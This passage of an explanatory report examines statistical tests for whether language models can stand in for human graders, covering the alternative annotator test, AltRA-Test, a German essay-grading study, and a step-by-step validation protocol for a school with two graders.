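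The allowance therefore makes this a non-inferiority test with a generous margin. In Calderon and colleagues' data, almost every model passed on almost every dataset when the allowance was above 0.3, and almost none did when it was below 0.05. A program can win this test against a person without being as good as that person, so any report of a pass should state the allowance.

*BLUEX v2* shows how generous the margin can be. With only two human graders and binary marks, the test reduces to comparing agreement rates. The program's shortfalls of 5 and 7.5 points would pass with a margin of 15 or 20 points. When people agree on 94.5% of items, a 20-point margin is more than three times their 5.5% rate of disagreement.

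Ties cause another problem when one mark is very common. On one criterion for news summaries, people gave the top score 89% of the time, and Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a program that always gave the top score would pass their test. They suggest giving more weight to items with rarer marks. They also prove that the best possible program on their test always predicts the majority vote, or the average for scores, so a program can't score better on the test by being right when most of the graders are wrong.

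The test can run with two people, but Calderon and colleagues consider this less reliable. Leaving one out means comparing against one person instead of a group, so an odd habit of either grader can decide the result. Marking more answers doesn't fix this, because it only measures the same two people more precisely.

Results can depend heavily on which people do the grading. In the Thai bar-exam study, the human examiners' alpha was 0.22 when one examiner was left out and 0.76 when another was. In *How to Evaluate Medical AI* (Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues, 2025), seven physicians and several language models gave diagnoses for 360 medical dialogues, and a model's score could differ several-fold depending on which physician served as the reference.

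Adding more human graders doesn't help if the evaluator picks the comparison that most favors the model. One measure that Kopanichuk and colleagues propose divides a model's agreement with the physician it matches best by the agreement between the two physicians who agree least. Three models passed this test for their top diagnosis even though their average agreement with physicians was 12% lower than the physicians' average agreement with one another. The paper also reports the ratio of averages, which is the fairer comparison.

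When only one expert is available, Calderon and colleagues suggest recruiting non-experts and testing whether the program's grades or the non-experts' grades are closer to the expert's. Like the RAND study of non-expert graders, this tests the program only as a replacement for the non-experts.

### AltRA-Test

The original test requires the same three people to mark every item, which few projects can arrange. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Each item still needs at least three human marks, but different people can mark different items. The original test could not have been applied to 11 of the 20 datasets studied in the paper.

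AltRA-Test resamples the items thousands of times, though the published experiments used only 300 resamples. For each item in a resample, it draws three human marks and makes a copy in which the program's mark replaces one of them. It then calculates Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human marks and for the mixed marks. The program passes if alpha falls by less than a set margin in at least 95% of the resamples.

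By default, the margin is 10% of the human disagreement (1 − alpha). If the human alpha is 0.70, the mixed alpha can be up to 0.03 lower, and if it is 0.90, up to 0.01 lower. The drop in the mixed alpha understates the program's shortfall because the program replaces only one of the three marks on each item. One of the three pairs of marks is still between two humans, so a drop of 0.03 in the mixed alpha corresponds to a drop of about 0.045 between the program and a human.

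When people agree closely, this test is still much stricter than the earlier one. The reviewers in *BLUEX v2* had a kappa of 0.82, so by the same arithmetic a program's kappa with a human could fall short of that by only about 0.03. The actual shortfalls were 0.13 and 0.18.

Omar and colleagues tested AltRA-Test on simulated marks, where they knew which programs made fewer errors than people. Programs better than people passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% of the time with 200. Worse programs passed less than 5% of the time. At any rate of wrong passes, AltRA-Test accepted more of the better programs than the original test did.

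They then tried 18 models on the 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the default prompting method, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. With the best of up to five prompting methods for each model, they passed in 95, or 47%. The second figure is somewhat inflated, because a model with several chances to pass is more likely to pass by luck. An evaluator should choose the prompting method using answers that are not in the test, then run the test once.

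Success depended more on the task than on the model. Every text model passed on restaurant reviews and none passed on persuasiveness. One image dataset had known correct labels, so the test's results could be compared with accuracy. Nine combinations of model and prompting method were at least as accurate as the average person on that dataset, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test works, though recognising objects in photographs is very different from grading essays.

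Models that passed with all 300 items needed a median of 111 items to pass. This figure leaves out models that would have needed more than 300, so a model close to the margin may need a much larger sample. In four cases a model left alpha unchanged or raised it but still failed, because the result was too uncertain to rule out an unacceptable loss.

A pass means little if the humans barely agree, because their disagreement widens the margin. In simulations, a program giving random marks could pass when the human alpha was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2, which is still far too low for many uses of marks. A program can also pass while disagreeing with some of the graders. On a dataset about chatbot safety, four models passed against all the graders together, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups.

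For rubric items, the evaluator should resample whole answers instead of single items, for the same reason as before.

### One or two humans replaced in a real assessment

In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) tried replacing the human graders of 631 German answers by economics and medical students. Between two and five trained people had marked each answer. The researchers evaluated 103 criteria, including an overall score for each task, and tested 15 open-weight models with many different prompts. Each replacement was a single model with a single prompt. The "ensemble" in the title refers to using different models and prompts for different criteria, not to a vote among several.

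When a model replaced a person, agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) stayed the same or rose in only 14.6% of the 20,464 combinations of model, prompt, criterion and replaced person. But if the evaluator picks the best combination for each criterion, a model could replace a person without lowering alpha on 91 of the 103 criteria.

For each criterion, the researchers picked the best of about 200 combinations using the same answers on which they reported the results. Some of the chosen combinations probably came out ahead by luck and would do worse on new answers. Baumartz and colleagues call these best-case results and say that people should check a program on each task and criterion before using it.

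Many of the criteria were also easy to match because the human graders agreed so poorly on them. Only 5 of the 31 economics criteria and 32 of the 72 medical ones reached even tentatively acceptable agreement. On whether an essay about saving energy reached a clear conclusion, alpha among the human graders was 0.035. Replacing a grader who marks differently from the others can raise alpha even if that grader was right.

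Replacing two of the three human graders looked slightly easier than replacing one. In the main part of the study, the best combination maintained alpha on 93 criteria when two people were replaced, compared with 89 when one was. But if two of the three graders are programs, one of the three pairs being compared contains no human. The models tended to agree with one another more than people did, which raises alpha even if their marks are poor.

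At least one program also passed the alternative annotator test on 90 of the criteria, with an allowance of 0.15. About 42% of program-criterion pairs passed, while 14.6% of replacements kept alpha from falling. These percentages count different things, but the gap is consistent with the test's allowance being generous.

### A protocol for two graders and a small budget

Suppose a school has 2,000 essays, a rubric with four binary items, and two human graders, the second of whom has time for 120 essays. The following plan would make good use of the second grader's time.

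1. Before the test, write down what the marks will decide, which agreement statistic matters most and the largest acceptable shortfall. With disagreement like that in *BLUEX v2* and a within-answer correlation of 0.3, 100 essays can usually support a margin of about 7 points for the four items together. If the school can't accept a 7-point shortfall, it needs more double grading or should keep human graders.
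2. Use 20 essays to train both people, clarify the rubric and adjust the program's instructions. Then fix the rubric, the model and the instructions, and leave these essays out of the test.
3. Choose the other 100 essays at random. Have both people and the program mark them independently, and keep a copy of the original marks.
4. Compare the program's average agreement with the two people to their agreement with each other, and resample whole essays to get an interval for the difference. Check each rubric item separately as well, although the intervals for single items will be wide.
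5. Use the program only if the whole interval lies below the margin and human–human agreement is high enough for the decision. If the whole interval lies above the margin, reject the program. If the interval includes the margin, the result is inconclusive, and the first grader should keep marking.
6. Plan any second batch of essays before seeing the first results. Checking twice gives a poor program two chances to pass, but using 97.5% intervals both times keeps the overall risk at or below that of a single 95% interval.
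7. If colleagues can help, ask five of them to mark 20 of the test essays each. All 100 essays will then have three human marks, enough to try AltRA-Test, and the result will depend less on the habits of two people. Without this help, the school should say that it has compared the program with these two graders only.
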